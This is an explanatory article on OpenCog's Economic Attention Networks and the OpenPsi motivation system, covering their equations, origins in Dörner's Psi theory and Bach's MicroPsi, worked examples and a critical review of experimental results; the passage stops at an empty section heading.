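# Attention and motivation in OpenCog: Economic Attention Networks and OpenPsi

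## OpenCog's design and the psychology it borrowed

OpenCog is an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle unfamiliar problems in many fields about as flexibly as a person can. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training, has led it since its launch in 2008. The design connects several different AI programs to one shared store of knowledge, and two components steer the rest. Economic Attention Networks (ECAN) use a scheme modeled on money to divide processor time and memory among the items in the store. OpenPsi gives the system a set of needs and derives goals, moods and choices of action from them.

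Attention and motivation depend on each other. A system with limited computing power can work on only a small part of its knowledge at any moment, and which part it should work on depends on its goals. Those goals, in turn, are of little use if the system never processes the knowledge relevant to them.

### The AtomSpace and the programs that share it

OpenCog's shared store is the AtomSpace, which *What Kind of Programming Language Best Suits Integrative AGI?* (2020) defines as a "large, distributed, weighted labeled metagraph." A link in an ordinary graph joins two nodes, but a link in a metagraph can join any number of nodes and can also point to other links. OpenCog's developers call both nodes and links "Atoms." One Atom might stand for the concept of food, another for the claim that berries are food, and a third could point to that claim to record that a particular person believes it.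 One reason for using this format, according to *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), is that it suits both complex statements and program code, so procedures can be kept in the same store as facts.

Atoms carry numbers as well as labels. A statement's most important numbers form its truth value, which combines a probability with a measure of how much evidence supports it. A link from "berries" to "food" might have a probability of 0.9 after ten observations and the same probability after ten thousand, but with far higher confidence.

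For example, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), OpenCog's system for reasoning with uncertain statements, takes existing Atoms from the store as premises and adds new Atoms to it as conclusions. It computes each conclusion's truth value from those of the premises. Suppose an agent in a virtual world has estimated that 90% of the things in a basket are food, that 80% of food restores energy, and that 10% of non-food does. If the last two percentages are the same for things in the basket, the probability that a thing from the basket restores energy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.73. The new link can then serve as a premise. PLN can chain such steps forward from what the agent knows or backward from a question.

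Other programs work on the same Atoms. MOSES evolves small programs by variation and selection, a pattern miner searches for structures that recur in the store, and other routines form new concepts by clustering or blending old ones. In OpenCogPrime, Goertzel's design for a general intelligence built on OpenCog, some of this activity serves explicit goals, and the rest runs continually in the background without a particular goal.

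Goertzel's reason for putting such different methods together is an idea he calls cognitive synergy. Each method runs into problems where the number of possibilities explodes, and his hope is that different methods will run into trouble in different places. Goertzel (2018), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, tries to make this exact. For each pattern that a process might bring about in the system's state, he multiplies four numbers: how far the pattern would advance the system's goals, the confidence in that estimate, the probability that the process can bring the pattern about, and the confidence in that probability. The largest such product measures how well the process knows how to go on, and

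stuckness = 1 − (largest product).

A process whose best option scores 0.8 on all four counts still has a stuckness of about 0.59, since 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59. Two processes have more synergy the more often, over many situations, exactly one of them is stuck.

Goertzel gives the example of a system that has concluded that Bob is nice and would benefit from finding out whether Bob is helpful. Logical inference may get there slowly or not at all. The system can instead translate the problem into terms that evolutionary learning can use, run that process, and translate the answer back. Synergy requires these three steps together to use far fewer resources than inference alone. Goertzel conjectures that this happens when two processes are similar enough for translation to be easy, yet different enough that they do not fail on the same problems.

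This is a plausible account of what synergy would be, but it is much weaker as evidence that OpenCog has it. Goertzel offers conjectures, not theorems, and calls his application of them to OpenCog "hand-wavy." Even for clustering and concept blending, where he thinks the synergy is clear in principle, he reports no systematic empirical study.

### Why attention is central

A store of a million Atoms contains about 500 billion pairs. Many of those pairs are possible starting points for an inference, and each inference adds more Atoms. Almost all of the possible steps are useless for any given purpose, so a reasoning system of this kind depends heavily on inference control, the choice of which steps to take. Goertzel and colleagues call it the biggest challenge for PLN and for every other logical reasoning system. They prefer to let the system solve easy problems, mine the record for sequences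 of steps that worked, and use those to guide inference on slightly harder problems. They add that this approach needs significant scale to succeed. A small system therefore needs a method that takes less computation in the meantime, and even a large one would benefit from filtering the options before it reasons.

ECAN does that filtering by giving each Atom a short-term importance (STI), which governs its priority for processor time, and a long-term importance (LTI), which governs whether it stays in memory. The Atoms with the highest STI make up the attentional focus, OpenCog's working memory. PLN and the other programs work preferentially on important Atoms and raise the STI of those that prove useful. ECAN then spreads some of that importance to connected Atoms.

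On paper, the pairing of PLN and ECAN is the clearest case of synergy in the design, because each helps the other. PLN can use importance to choose between premises when it has no grounds of its own for preferring one. It can also create new connections from an important Atom when ECAN has no more to follow. But this feedback loop can go wrong, since Atoms that receive attention are the most likely to receive more. Goertzel and colleagues acknowledge the danger when they write of tuning ECAN to avoid both obsessiveness and scatter-brainedness.

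ECAN only approximates the best possible allocation of attention. In principle, one could treat the movement of importance between Atoms as a series of decisions and compute the best series by dynamic programming, a standard method for such problems. *Patterns of Cognition* (2021) calls this "insanely expensive" and describes ECAN's spreading of importance as a "crude but cheap approximation" to it. Attention allocation is only useful if it takes much less computation than it saves.

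All of this assumes that some Atoms matter more than others. In ECAN, an Atom's importance is supposed to reflect its part in actions that serve the system's current goals. ECAN has no account of where those goals come from, so OpenCog's developers turned to psychology for one.

### Dörner's Psi theory

Dietrich Dörner, a psychologist at the University of Bamberg, developed the Psi theory to explain how people act in complex situations. It was an attractive source for programmers because it was already partly implemented in software. Dörner, Levi and colleagues report in *Der agentenorientierte, sozionische Ansatz mit PSI* that large parts of the theory exist as software that can move about on its own in almost any environment and provide for its needs. The theory also builds motivation and emotion into the cognitive system, whereas Soar and ACT-R, two better-known and long-established architectures,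 focus on problem solving. *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* draws the same contrast.

The theory starts from needs, and Güss, Burger and Dörner (2017) list five in *The Role of Motivation in Complex Problem Solving*: existential needs (thirst, hunger and the avoidance of pain), sexuality, affiliation with a group, certainty (being able to predict the environment), and competence (being able to master it). The need for competence becomes active whenever any other need does, because every unmet need raises the question of whether the person can do something about it.

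A need has a target, or set point, and the distance from the target produces an urge to act. Bach, in *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*, writes this as

urge = |v − c|,

where v is the target value and c the current one. If an agent's water level should be 1.0 and has fallen to 0.6, the urge to drink is 0.4. Levels also decay by themselves, so an agent that does nothing will sooner or later have a reason to do something.

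An urge becomes a motive, and can guide action, when it is linked to a goal, a situation the agent has learned to associate with relief, such as standing at a well. Several motives usually compete, and in the theory the agent chooses among them by expectancy (the estimated chance of success) and value (the strength of the need). Suppose its urge to eat is 0.7 and its urge to drink is 0.4, but it has a 30% chance of finding food and a 90% chance of reaching water. Multiplying urge by chance gives 0.21 for food and 0.36 for water, so the agent goes to drink although it is hungrier than it is thirsty. A selection threshold then favors the chosen motive over its rivals. Without it, the agent might turn back for food halfway to the well, and then turn around again.

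The agent learns from how its actions change its needs. Moving a need toward its target level produces a pleasure signal, and moving it away produces distress. Because the signal depends on the change rather than the level, a very thirsty agent gets a pleasure signal from its first sip even though it is still thirsty. The pleasure signal strengthens the link between the urge and the situation that relieved it. *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture* (Bach, 2016) shows that the reinforcement also runs backward along the agent's memory of the events that led to the relief, and the remembered sequence can then serve as a plan.

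The same mechanism also accounts for curiosity and practice. An unfamiliar object leaves the agent's need for certainty unmet. Exploring the object relieves that need, much as water relieves thirst, so the designer doesn't have to reward the agent for exploring.

The theory's most distinctive claim is that an emotion is a configuration of the whole system, not the product of a separate module for anger or fear. The configuration consists of the state of the agent's needs, its pleasure or distress signals, and a few modulators, which are global settings that change how the agent thinks and acts without changing its goals. The modulators include arousal, the selection threshold, the resolution level, which sets how much detail goes into thinking, and the securing rate, which sets how often the agent checks its surroundings. In Bach's account, anger arises when an obstacle, usually another agent,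 has blocked an important goal. Arousal and the selection threshold are then high, the resolution level is low, and the agent's aim shifts toward punishing whoever is in the way. Anxiety combines uncertainty and low competence with arousal and frequent checking. Joy and bliss both involve a strong reward signal and differ only in arousal, which is high in joy and low in bliss.

Güss and colleagues illustrate this with a person thinking aloud while playing a firefighting simulation. He cannot work out how helicopters collect water, and as fires spread he says the "water thing is making me mad." In their interpretation, his need for competence is frustrated, his arousal rises and his resolution level falls, so he stops considering alternatives. This is reasonable, but they already held the theory and were interpreting a single transcript. The paper's predictions about needs and problem solving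 are proposed for later tests.

The functional argument seems to me stronger than the illustration, and it

 also bears on OpenCog's own problem. Modulators control how widely and how deeply the agent searches its memory and plans, and so they cut the amount of processing. An agent in danger gains more from a fast, coarse decision than from a careful one that comes too late. On this view emotion is itself a way of rationing thought, which puts it close to what ECAN does. Whether a system in such a configuration has an emotion, or only behaves as if it had one, is a further question, which Bach raises and the mechanism alone does not settle.

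### Bach's MicroPsi

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, turned the Psi theory into MicroPsi, a framework that AI researchers could use. He built the first version between 2003 and 2007 and began a second in 2012. According to the MicroPsi Project's website, he did this because Dörner had written for psychologists, and his theory had had little influence on computer scientists who design agents. MicroPsi restates the theory in more abstract and formal terms and adds concepts for memory, attention and how categories are built.

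Bach also revised the needs, which he calls demands, and sorted them into physiological, social and cognitive groups. Compared with the five needs above, his set adds aesthetics, which directs the agent toward order and better representations, and "internal legitimacy," which is conformity to norms the agent has made its own. It leaves out sexuality, as he acknowledges. It also leaves out survival, which follows from the agent seeking food and avoiding injury.

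Each demand has a weight relative to the others, a gain from satisfaction, a loss from frustration, and a rate of decay. Bach proposes that differences in these numbers could account for differences in personality. An agent whose competence and certainty decay quickly and suffer large losses will need constant reassurance and react badly to failure, which resembles neuroticism. The proposal is neat, but four parameters for each of the four demands he uses give the modeler sixteen adjustable numbers to reproduce five personality traits. A match would show that the model can express the traits, but it would be weak evidence that people work that way.

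The more important point for OpenCog is that there are many needs. Bach holds that no single quantity drives human behavior, whereas AI researchers commonly train an agent to maximize a single reward or describe its aims with a single utility function. In his slides on MicroPsi, he treats the human mind as the solution to a specific set of control problems, with general intelligence as a by-product. Every goal serves at least one built-in demand, but the goals themselves can be learned.

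The contrast is less sharp than it may look, because an agent that must choose between food and company has to compare them, and the weights put them on a common scale. The practical difference is satiation. A need that has reached its target stops producing an urge, and another need takes over, whereas an agent that maximizes an unbounded reward always has a reason to get more. A utility function could be written to behave like a set of needs, but the Psi approach starts from that behavior.

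Goertzel and colleagues call this line of work "in some ways crude and oversimplified," but think it adequately explains how emotion connects with the rest of a cognitive system. They also see it as a way to give an AI rough analogues of human emotions, where its builders want them, and to think about emotions quite unlike ours.

### From Webmind to Hyperon

OpenCog's ideas date back to the late 1990s, when Goertzel worked on Webmind, a system of many software agents spread over the internet, each carrying out its own mix of functions. The hardware of the time could not support it. His next system, the Novamente Cognition Engine, kept much of Webmind's philosophy but reversed its organization, so that a small number of cognitive processes took turns working on the nodes and links of a central AtomSpace. Goertzel thinks this suited ordinary computers better because they keep memory and processor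 separate. Novamente produced research papers and limited practical uses, mainly in language processing and signal analysis.

In 2008 the team released large parts of Novamente's code as OpenCog. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sponsored the project. This sponsorship looks unusual in hindsight because MIRI came to strongly doubt that anyone could build such systems safely.

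OpenPsi followed within a few years. Cai Zhenhua's 2011 doctoral thesis explored implementing Bach's model in OpenCog, using simple agents in a simulated 3D world. Hong Kong became a center of the work. Goertzel set out the full OpenCogPrime design in a two-volume book, *Engineering General Intelligence*, in 2014, and later renamed the design PrimeAGI. His 2018 paper on synergy lists his affiliation as the OpenCog Foundation in Hong Kong.

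By about 2020, the software was clearly difficult to use and did not scale well. When Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected it to a deep learning library, OpenCog proved far slower than the neural networks it was working with. Several developers decided to rebuild the system almost from scratch as Hyperon, and the older system became known as OpenCog Classic. Hyperon keeps the AtomSpace and adds a programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are made of Atoms and can rewrite the AtomSpace that contains them. When Goertzel and colleagues described Hyperon in October 2023, the team was still moving ECAN and PLN over to it.

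## How ECAN allocates importance, and what tests of it found

*Economic Attention Networks* (Ikle’, Pitt and colleagues, 2009) presents ECAN's basic equations, which treat STI and LTI as two separate artificial currencies, so an Atom can have plenty of one and little of the other. In a 2017 message to OpenCog's mailing list, *Thoughts on ECAN testing, weak links, etc*, Goertzel gives the example of a system that reads encyclopedia articles and already has a large store of word meanings and everyday facts. The sentences it has just read have high STI and low LTI, so they get its attention briefly before others replace them, but the system keeps the word meanings because their LTI is high.

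An Atom enters the attentional focus when its STI passes a threshold. A HebbianLink from A to B stores the probability that B is in the focus when A is, and an InverseHebbianLink stores the probability that B is not. The links are named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together.

### One cycle of the economy

A cycle begins when a process such as PLN finds an Atom useful and sends it a "stimulus." After an inference step, for example, the stimulus depends on how much the step raised the system's confidence in what it knows. ECAN turns the stimulus into wages, which it pays from a central fund. It also collects rent, which goes back to the fund, so that

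new STI = old STI − rent + wages.

The 2009 wage formula applies to memory experiments in which the researchers stimulate a chosen pattern of Atoms. It divides one amount of wages equally among the Atoms in the pattern and a second, equal amount among all the others. If 10 out of 100 Atoms belong to the pattern, each of them receives nine times as much as an Atom outside it. If 50 belong, all Atoms receive the same wage and the pattern doesn't stand out. As printed, the formula suits only small patterns, unless the second amount was meant to have a minus sign.

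For an Atom whose STI, s, is above zero, the rent is

rent = R × max(0, ½ log(20s / M)),

where R is a parameter and M is the highest STI that any Atom has held recently. An Atom with zero or negative STI pays nothing, and neither does one with no more than a twentieth of M. Above that level the rent rises slowly. Suppose that Atoms A, B and C hold 100, 50 and 0, that R is 1 and M is 100, and that the logarithm is natural. The rents are about 1.50, 1.15 and 0. A has twice as much as B but pays only 0.35 more, so rent takes 1.5% of A's holding and 2.3% of B's.

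Spreading moves far more STI than this. In the simplest version only Atoms in the focus spread, and a cap, MaxSpread, limits the share that each can give away in one cycle. If the strengths of an Atom's outgoing links add up to more than the cap, ECAN scales them down in proportion. For a spreading Atom j, with a link of strength c_ij to Atom i, the share that goes to i is

d_ij = c_ij × MaxSpread / (sum of j's link strengths),

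and j keeps 1 − MaxSpread. If the sum is below the cap, ECAN uses the link strengths as they are and j keeps the remainder. A negative connection reverses the direction of the flow. Together the shares form a matrix D, and multiplying the list of holdings by D gives the new holdings.

This example uses the same three Atoms and ignores rent and wages. Only A is in the focus, its links to B and C have strengths 0.6 and 0.2, and the cap is 0.4. The strengths add up to 0.8, twice the cap, so ECAN halves them to 0.3 and 0.1. A gives 30 to B and 10 to C and keeps 60.

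| Atom | STI at the start | Rent due | STI after spreading alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.50 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 1.15 | 80 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 150 | 2.65 | 150 |

B now has more importance than A. If the threshold for the focus were 75, B would replace A in the focus and spread importance along its own links in the next cycle. Attention can shift in this way from one topic to a related one without any process selecting the new topic.

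Unlike ordinary activation spreading, ECAN leaves the total unchanged. In many neural networks, A could raise B by 30 and C by 10 and still stay at 100, which would bring the total to 190. The designer then needs some form of decay to stop activation from building up across the network. In ECAN, an Atom can gain STI only if other Atoms or the central fund lose it. This fixed budget makes STI a natural way to ration processor time, which is also limited. A few Atoms can still hold most of the STI.

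Before spreading STI, the equations rescale all holdings to run from 0 to 1, and afterwards they convert them back. This conserves the total only if the conversion uses the original minimum and maximum. Stretching the new holdings to fill the old range instead would turn 60, 80 and 10 into about 71, 100 and 0, creating about 21 units of STI. ECAN also keeps the amount in circulation within a target range by adjusting rent and, if necessary, charging every Atom the same tax. The controller can also add or remove currency, but Ikle’ and colleagues describe this as unusual.

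ECAN also revises the links. It divides each Atom's STI by the recent maximum, or by the recent minimum if the STI is negative, and multiplies the results for each pair of Atoms. The product, called conj, is high when both are important. The printed rule for the new link strength is

c′ = ConjDecay × conj + (1 − conj) × c,

where c is the old strength and ConjDecay is a parameter. This looks like a misprint. Suppose two Atoms are both at the maximum, so that conj is 1, and that their link is 0.6 and ConjDecay is 0.1. The link would fall to 0.1 just when the two Atoms had been important together. An ordinary running average, with (1 − ConjDecay) in the last term, would raise it to 0.64, which is what a HebbianLink needs. The signs are also doubtful. If the recent minimum is a negative number, dividing a negative STI by it gives a positive result, and a positive link can never become an inverse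 one. Using the size of the minimum without its sign would fix this.

Finally, ECAN forgets a fixed percentage of links, those with the lowest LTI, and a separate process can remove low-LTI Atoms from memory. LTI has its own wages and rent, with equations of the same form as those for STI.

### Does the system settle?

Ikle’ and colleagues also wanted ECAN to serve as an associative memory, a system that recovers a whole stored pattern from a noisy version of it. The standard example is the Hopfield network, a neural network that stores patterns in the connections between its units. Given a cue, it changes step by step until it settles on a stored pattern. ECAN can do this only if it settles too, and the 2009 paper offers a theorem that it does for suitable settings.

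The theorem concerns a version in which each Atom spreads with a probability that depends on its STI:

g(s) = [tanh(shape × (s − boundary)) + 1] / 2.

With a boundary of 75 and a shape of 0.1, an Atom with an STI of 100 spreads in about 99% of cycles, and one with an STI of 50 spreads in about 1%. A larger shape value makes this transition sharper. According to the theorem, for some range of shape values, the dynamics converge to an attracting fixed point, a state that the network approaches from nearby and then stays in.

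In the proof, f is the rent-and-wage step, and g(f(s)) is the result of applying f and then g to s. For an Atom that pays no rent, f only adds a constant, so its slope is 1. The slope of g is never more than half the shape parameter. If that parameter is between 0 and 2, the combined function therefore has a slope below 1, and applying it to any two starting values brings them closer together. By the contraction mapping theorem, it has a single fixed point. The case with rent is similar.

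The proof establishes much less than the theorem states. It tracks a single number and leaves out the matrix D, through which Atoms affect one another. It also takes the output of g, which is a probability of spreading, and feeds it back in as if it were the Atom's next STI. Without rent, all of the contraction comes from g, since adding the same constant to two holdings doesn't change the difference between them. The theorem does not show that ECAN must settle, though it may well do so under sensible settings, and its designers report that this version performed "completely acceptably" in their experiments.

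A second version, Variant 2, pays welfare to Atoms that lose more than they receive and taxes those that receive more than they lose, so that the average gap between income and outgoings tends toward zero. The paper outlines why this should converge but leaves the proof for later, and adds that convergence is not always desirable.

That last point matters more for attention than for memory, because a memory should settle on the right pattern and stop, while a thinking system has to move on to another.

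### ECAN as a memory

The first tests used ECAN only as a memory. Ikle’ and colleagues imprinted patterns by stimulating sets of Atoms. They found that ECAN could generally store about as many patterns as a Hopfield network with the same number of nodes and links, but only if each pattern fit within the attentional focus.

This condition is less restrictive than it sounds. A pattern in a typical Hopfield experiment involves 20% to 50% of the units, but the researchers expected OpenCog's memories to be one or two orders of magnitude smaller, or 2 to 50 Atoms each in a network of 1,000. They found the result "reasonably satisfying" because it means that ECAN best remembers what it was able to attend to. The result also means that someone has to set the size of the focus to suit the memories. The researchers suggested that the system could do this itself by trying different thresholds, but they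 had not worked out a rule.

In preliminary work, ECAN could also store more if OpenCog created a new Atom to stand for each prominent stable pattern, which let PLN reason about the pattern as a single thing. All of these results are hard to weigh because the paper leaves the detailed figures for a later publication. They suggest that the dynamics can hold a pattern, but give little evidence about whether ECAN directs a reasoning system to the right knowledge.

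### ECAN as a guide to inference

Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues (2014), in *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation*, examined that question using two standard problems for Markov Logic Networks, another method of combining logic with probability. In one, the "smokes" problem, the task is to work out who in a handful of people is likely to have cancer, given facts about smoking and friendship. PLN gave probabilities of 0.62 for Edward, 0.50 for Anna, and 0.45 for both Bob and Frank. The Markov Logic Network gave 0.75, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.45 respectively. Both methods ranked the four people in the same order, except that PLN tied Bob and Frank.

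The other problem was sorting research papers into categories using their authors and citations. The full version has about 430,000 pieces of evidence, and the researchers also prepared a smaller one with 1,000. Human raters agree on the category 72% of the time. Simple statistical methods reach 66%, about the same as a Markov Logic Network. Harrigan and colleagues don't report a corresponding figure for PLN.

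ECAN offered "little added value" on either problem. The researchers' explanation is that the problems contain little irrelevant information, so attention has little to filter out. They predicted that ECAN would help if the smokes problem included irrelevant facts about the people in it. In the other problem, they thought that adding the words of each paper might help, because ECAN could spread importance from informative words to related ones. This explanation is reasonable, and they deserve credit for stating it before testing it, but it also means that they designed the next experiment around conditions in which they expected ECAN to succeed.

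Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation*, ran that experiment by adding random smokers to the smokes problem. Each had five random associates, so 20 extra smokers brought in 100 more people. The added smoking statements had a strength of 0.2 and the friendships 0.85. PLN used forward chaining from existing statements, selecting its starting points through small tournaments that favored Atoms with high STI. Each cycle consisted of five inference steps and one round of ECAN.

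When PLN reached a surprising conclusion, the system raised that conclusion's STI. "Bob smokes" counted as surprising if Bob's probability of smoking differed greatly from that of the average person in the store. The researchers measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and set

surprise = JSD × 10^JSD.

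The second factor exaggerates large differences. A divergence of 0.5 is five times as large as one of 0.1, but its surprise score is more than twelve times as large. The formula was chosen because it worked, and a better-motivated one was left for later.

They also had to change ECAN. With a fixed threshold, the focus sometimes grew so large that inference became slow and noisy, so they capped it at 30 Atoms. Rent and wages had let the central fund drift far from its starting level, which made the system erratic, so they rebalanced the two every cycle.

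With ECAN, the average number of cycles PLN needed over 100 runs to reach the right conclusions about Anna, Bob, Edward and Frank stayed in roughly the same range once noise rose above a very low level, although the researchers call the results "a bit erratic." Without ECAN, PLN failed to reach those conclusions once there was any appreciable noise.

This is the clearest evidence that ECAN can help PLN, and the difference is large. But the researchers acknowledge that this is a toy problem, and the comparison is with a reasoner that had almost no guidance. They did not test ECAN against simpler ways of pruning the search, such as ranking possible premises by surprise alone, without currency or spreading, or keeping only the 30 most recently useful Atoms. They also did not test it against working backward from the question, which is how PLN had solved the original problem in 2014. Any of these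 might have done nearly as well. The experiment therefore supports the claim that such a system needs some filter, but gives little reason to prefer ECAN over other filters.

The test also leaves out goals. ECAN is supposed to favor Atoms that serve the system's goals, but here it favored surprising ones. The surprising Atoms were also the useful ones because the researchers had made the noise unremarkable. In a larger store, many surprising facts would be irrelevant to the task.

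### Attention while reading

Goertzel's 2017 message proposed a much larger test. The system would first load WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, and ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. It would then read ten articles about insects and five about poisons, none of them about insecticide. If importance spread as intended, Atoms related to insecticide should appear in the focus. Another member of the list pointed out that an AI interested in extermination might look bad in public, and Goertzel suggested human biology and robots instead, with "cyborgs" as the expected result.

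The plan included comparing two versions of the system. After the articles on poisons, one would read another article about insects, and the other would read one about cars. Attention should return to insects faster than it moved to cars. Goertzel also wanted to repeat everything after the system had built HebbianLinks by reading Simple English Wikipedia, and expected the many weak links to improve the results.

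Such a comparison is better than watching a single run. A quicker return to insects would still be ambiguous, because the insect Atoms might have STI left over from the first ten articles. Repeating the test with and without the HebbianLinks would help separate the effect of leftover STI from that of the links.

In 2018 the group published a study of the system's attention as it read about insects and insecticides, and Goertzel and colleagues later listed the study among their practical experiments on working memory. Reading tests can show whether importance spreads to related concepts, as the spreading rule is designed to make it do, but not whether this helps the system reason. In 2017 Goertzel still described using ECAN to guide common-sense inference as the next step.

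### How good an approximation?

Goertzel views ECAN as a crude substitute for the best possible allocation that takes little computation, so another test could compare the two. In the ideal version that *Patterns of Cognition* describes, the state is the set of Atoms with their STI values, and each action moves some STI from one Atom to a connected one. The reward is any benefit the system gains soon afterwards and can attribute to those two Atoms. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

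Computing the best policy is impractical at realistic sizes because there are too many ways to allocate STI. If STI comes in units of 10, there are 136 ways to divide 150 among three Atoms, and about 230 billion ways to divide it among 30, the size of the focus in the 2016 experiment. A researcher could still compute the best policy for three Atoms and measure how far ECAN falls short of it. None of the published tests described above does this, so "crude" and "cheap" are informed descriptions of the design, not measurements. The comparison would also require a way to assign credit to individual Atoms. The formal treatment assumes that the credit for a chain of causes equals the sum of the credits for its parts, which is hard to guarantee when two facts are useful only in combination.

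In 2023 the Hyperon team planned to make ECAN faster and more efficient while moving it to the new system. iCog Labs, a company whose staff also took part in the 2014 tests, has since been rewriting ECAN in MeTTa. The code, *Economic Attention Networks (ECAN)*, runs on PeTTa, an implementation of MeTTa, and includes tests of individual parts, such as the routine that creates HebbianLinks. It also includes an experiment that uses WordNet and ConceptNet, as in Goertzel's 2017 plan, but the documentation contains no results from it.

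Hyperon's most visible application, OmegaClaw, also does not yet depend on this kind of control. It is an agent that combines a large language model with an AtomSpace for memory and reasoning. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* (2026), Goertzel listed "sophisticated inference control" among the things it still lacked.

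## How OpenPsi turns needs into actions

In the tests of ECAN, the researchers decided what should count as important. A complete OpenCog agent would have to decide this from its own needs, which OpenPsi tracks. Zhenhua Cai, Goertzel and several colleagues developed OpenPsi between 2011 and 2013 for characters in a computer game. Other developers later reused its action-selection method in conversational robots, and their discussions record most of the problems.

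### Needs, urges and emotions

OpenPsi formalizes part of Dörner's Psi theory and borrows some technical ideas from MicroPsi. The game characters had six needs: energy, water, integrity (freedom from physical damage), affiliation, certainty and competence. Each need worked like a tank that drains and refills. OpenPsi's code calls them "demands".

A need has to become an Atom before the rest of OpenCog can work on it. *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2013) gives each need a top-level goal, whose truth value is typically the need's average satisfaction over some period. If the energy goal has a truth value of 0.3 and a target of 1, the urge is the gap between them, 0.7.

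The choice of averaging period matters because a robot that spent nine hours at 0.9 and the last hour at 0.1 has still averaged 0.82 over the ten hours, which gives it little reason to look for a charger. Goertzel and colleagues therefore suggest that the same need can have separate short-term and long-term goals. These goals can conflict. For example, an agent that wants to please someone by surprising them can show them something now, or study first and surprise them more later. They say this problem has no easy solution.

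OpenPsi's modulators depend on the state of the agent's needs, as they do in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026), which adapts OpenPsi to dialogue. For example, if an enemy keeps hitting a game character that can't predict the next blow, the character's integrity and certainty fall, its arousal rises, and it checks its surroundings more often. This combination is close to what Bach calls anxiety, and it occurs without anyone writing a rule that an agent under attack should be afraid.

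*OpenPsi* (Cai, Goertzel and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of the model on a virtual robot in a game world inspired by Minecraft. The researchers ran three scenarios and judged that the robot's emotions fit the circumstances "quite well." This is a useful check on the program but a weak test of the theory, because the theory already specifies which states belong to which situations, so a program that follows it correctly should produce fitting emotions. The abstract mentions no comparison with a simpler model, such as a table that pairs each kind of event with an emotion.

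The researchers also looked at how the emotions changed over time. The psychologist Marc Lewis had proposed that an emotional episode has three phases. An event triggers it, feedback amplifies it, and then it settles into a stable state. Cai, Goertzel and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of a computational affective model inspired by Dörner's PSI theory*, reported "hints of phase transitions" of this kind in their simulations. The 2013 paper used the stronger word "evidences."

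The model could produce such a pattern because a failure lowers competence, which raises arousal and makes the agent's thinking coarser, and coarser thinking leads to more failures. But many systems with feedback change suddenly and then settle, so the resemblance to human emotion is weak evidence for the model. It matters more whether the modulators help. One could test this by running the same robot with its modulators fixed and seeing whether it meets its needs less well, but neither abstract reports such a comparison.

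### Rules for reaching goals

OpenPsi chooses actions with psi-rules. Goertzel (2012), in *CogPrime*, writes their general form as

Context ∧ Procedure → Goal.

If the context holds and the agent carries out the procedure, it can expect to achieve the goal, with a certainty given by the rule's truth value.

Soar and ACT-R also use rules that connect conditions to actions. According to Goertzel, OpenCog's rules differ mainly in that each has an uncertain truth value and can be incomplete, in which case other programs try to fill the gap. He illustrates this with virtual dogs, which the team had built in 2007 and 2008. A dog that wants food and knows that begging has worked before can use PLN to find a context in which it should work again, probably one with a friendly person. If the dog wants to please an owner who is saying "fetch," MOSES can search for a procedure that will please the owner.

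PLN also estimates the truth values. A dog that has often asked Bob for food can count how often he gave it some. If the dog has only asked him for toys, PLN can reason from the similarity between asking for toys and asking for food. If the dog has never asked Jim for anything, but Jim is similar to Bob in many ways, PLN can base its estimate on how Bob has responded.

PLN can also produce new goals. Suppose an agent needs novelty and learns that pictures from Bob usually satisfy that need. Getting a picture from Bob then becomes a subgoal, and the agent may learn that asking him for one works when he is nearby.

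Several rules usually apply at once. In *Change OpenPsi rule definition*, a GitHub discussion started by ferrouswheel (2019), another developer, Man Hin Leung, explained how OpenPsi chose between them. It gave each rule a weight based on at least four things: whether the rule's context held, its truth value, its STI, and the urges behind the goals it could satisfy. Rules with higher weights were more likely to be chosen.

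### A robot low on energy

Suppose a robot's urge for energy is 0.7 and its urge for affiliation is 0.3. A charger is in view and a person is nearby. Leung gave no formula, so this example multiplies the four quantities. STI runs from 0 to 1, and a context counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't.

| Context and action | Need | Context holds | Truth value | STI | Urge | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
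| Charger in view: drive to it | Energy | 1 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.504 |
| Person nearby: ask for a battery | Energy | 1 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.210 |
| Person nearby: start a conversation | Affiliation | 1 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.144 |
| Charging mat in view: roll onto it | Energy | 0 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |

If the chance of choosing a rule is proportional to its weight, the robot drives to the charger 59% of the time, asks for a battery 24% of the time, and starts a conversation 17% of the time. The charging mat is the most reliable source of energy, but none is in view.

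Suppose the robot drives to the charger and its urge for energy falls to 0.1. If nothing else has changed, the weight of the charger rule drops to 0.072, and conversation becomes the most likely choice. The success also raises the charger rule's truth value. If that value came from nine successes in ten attempts, it is now ten in eleven, or about 0.91.

OpenPsi is meant to supply the goal of getting energy, ECAN to narrow down the rules worth considering, and PLN to estimate how likely each is to work. Goals also help ECAN direct attention. In the 2013 design, top-level goals receive currency that they can pass to their subgoals, and they reward Atoms that help achieve them. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) similarly describes choosing between goals as adjusting the STI of the goal Atoms. A low battery should therefore raise the STI of the energy goal, and some of that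 importance should reach the charger rule.

In the example, lowering the charger rule's STI from 0.8 to 0.2 would reduce its weight to 0.126. The robot would then be more likely to start a conversation than to drive to the charger, even though its battery was low and it had information that the charger usually worked.

Leung's account also differs from the plan in that OpenPsi first evaluated the contexts of all the rules and only then calculated their weights. STI could therefore influence which rule was selected but could not save the time spent checking the others, although this makes little difference with four rules.

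### Robots that talk

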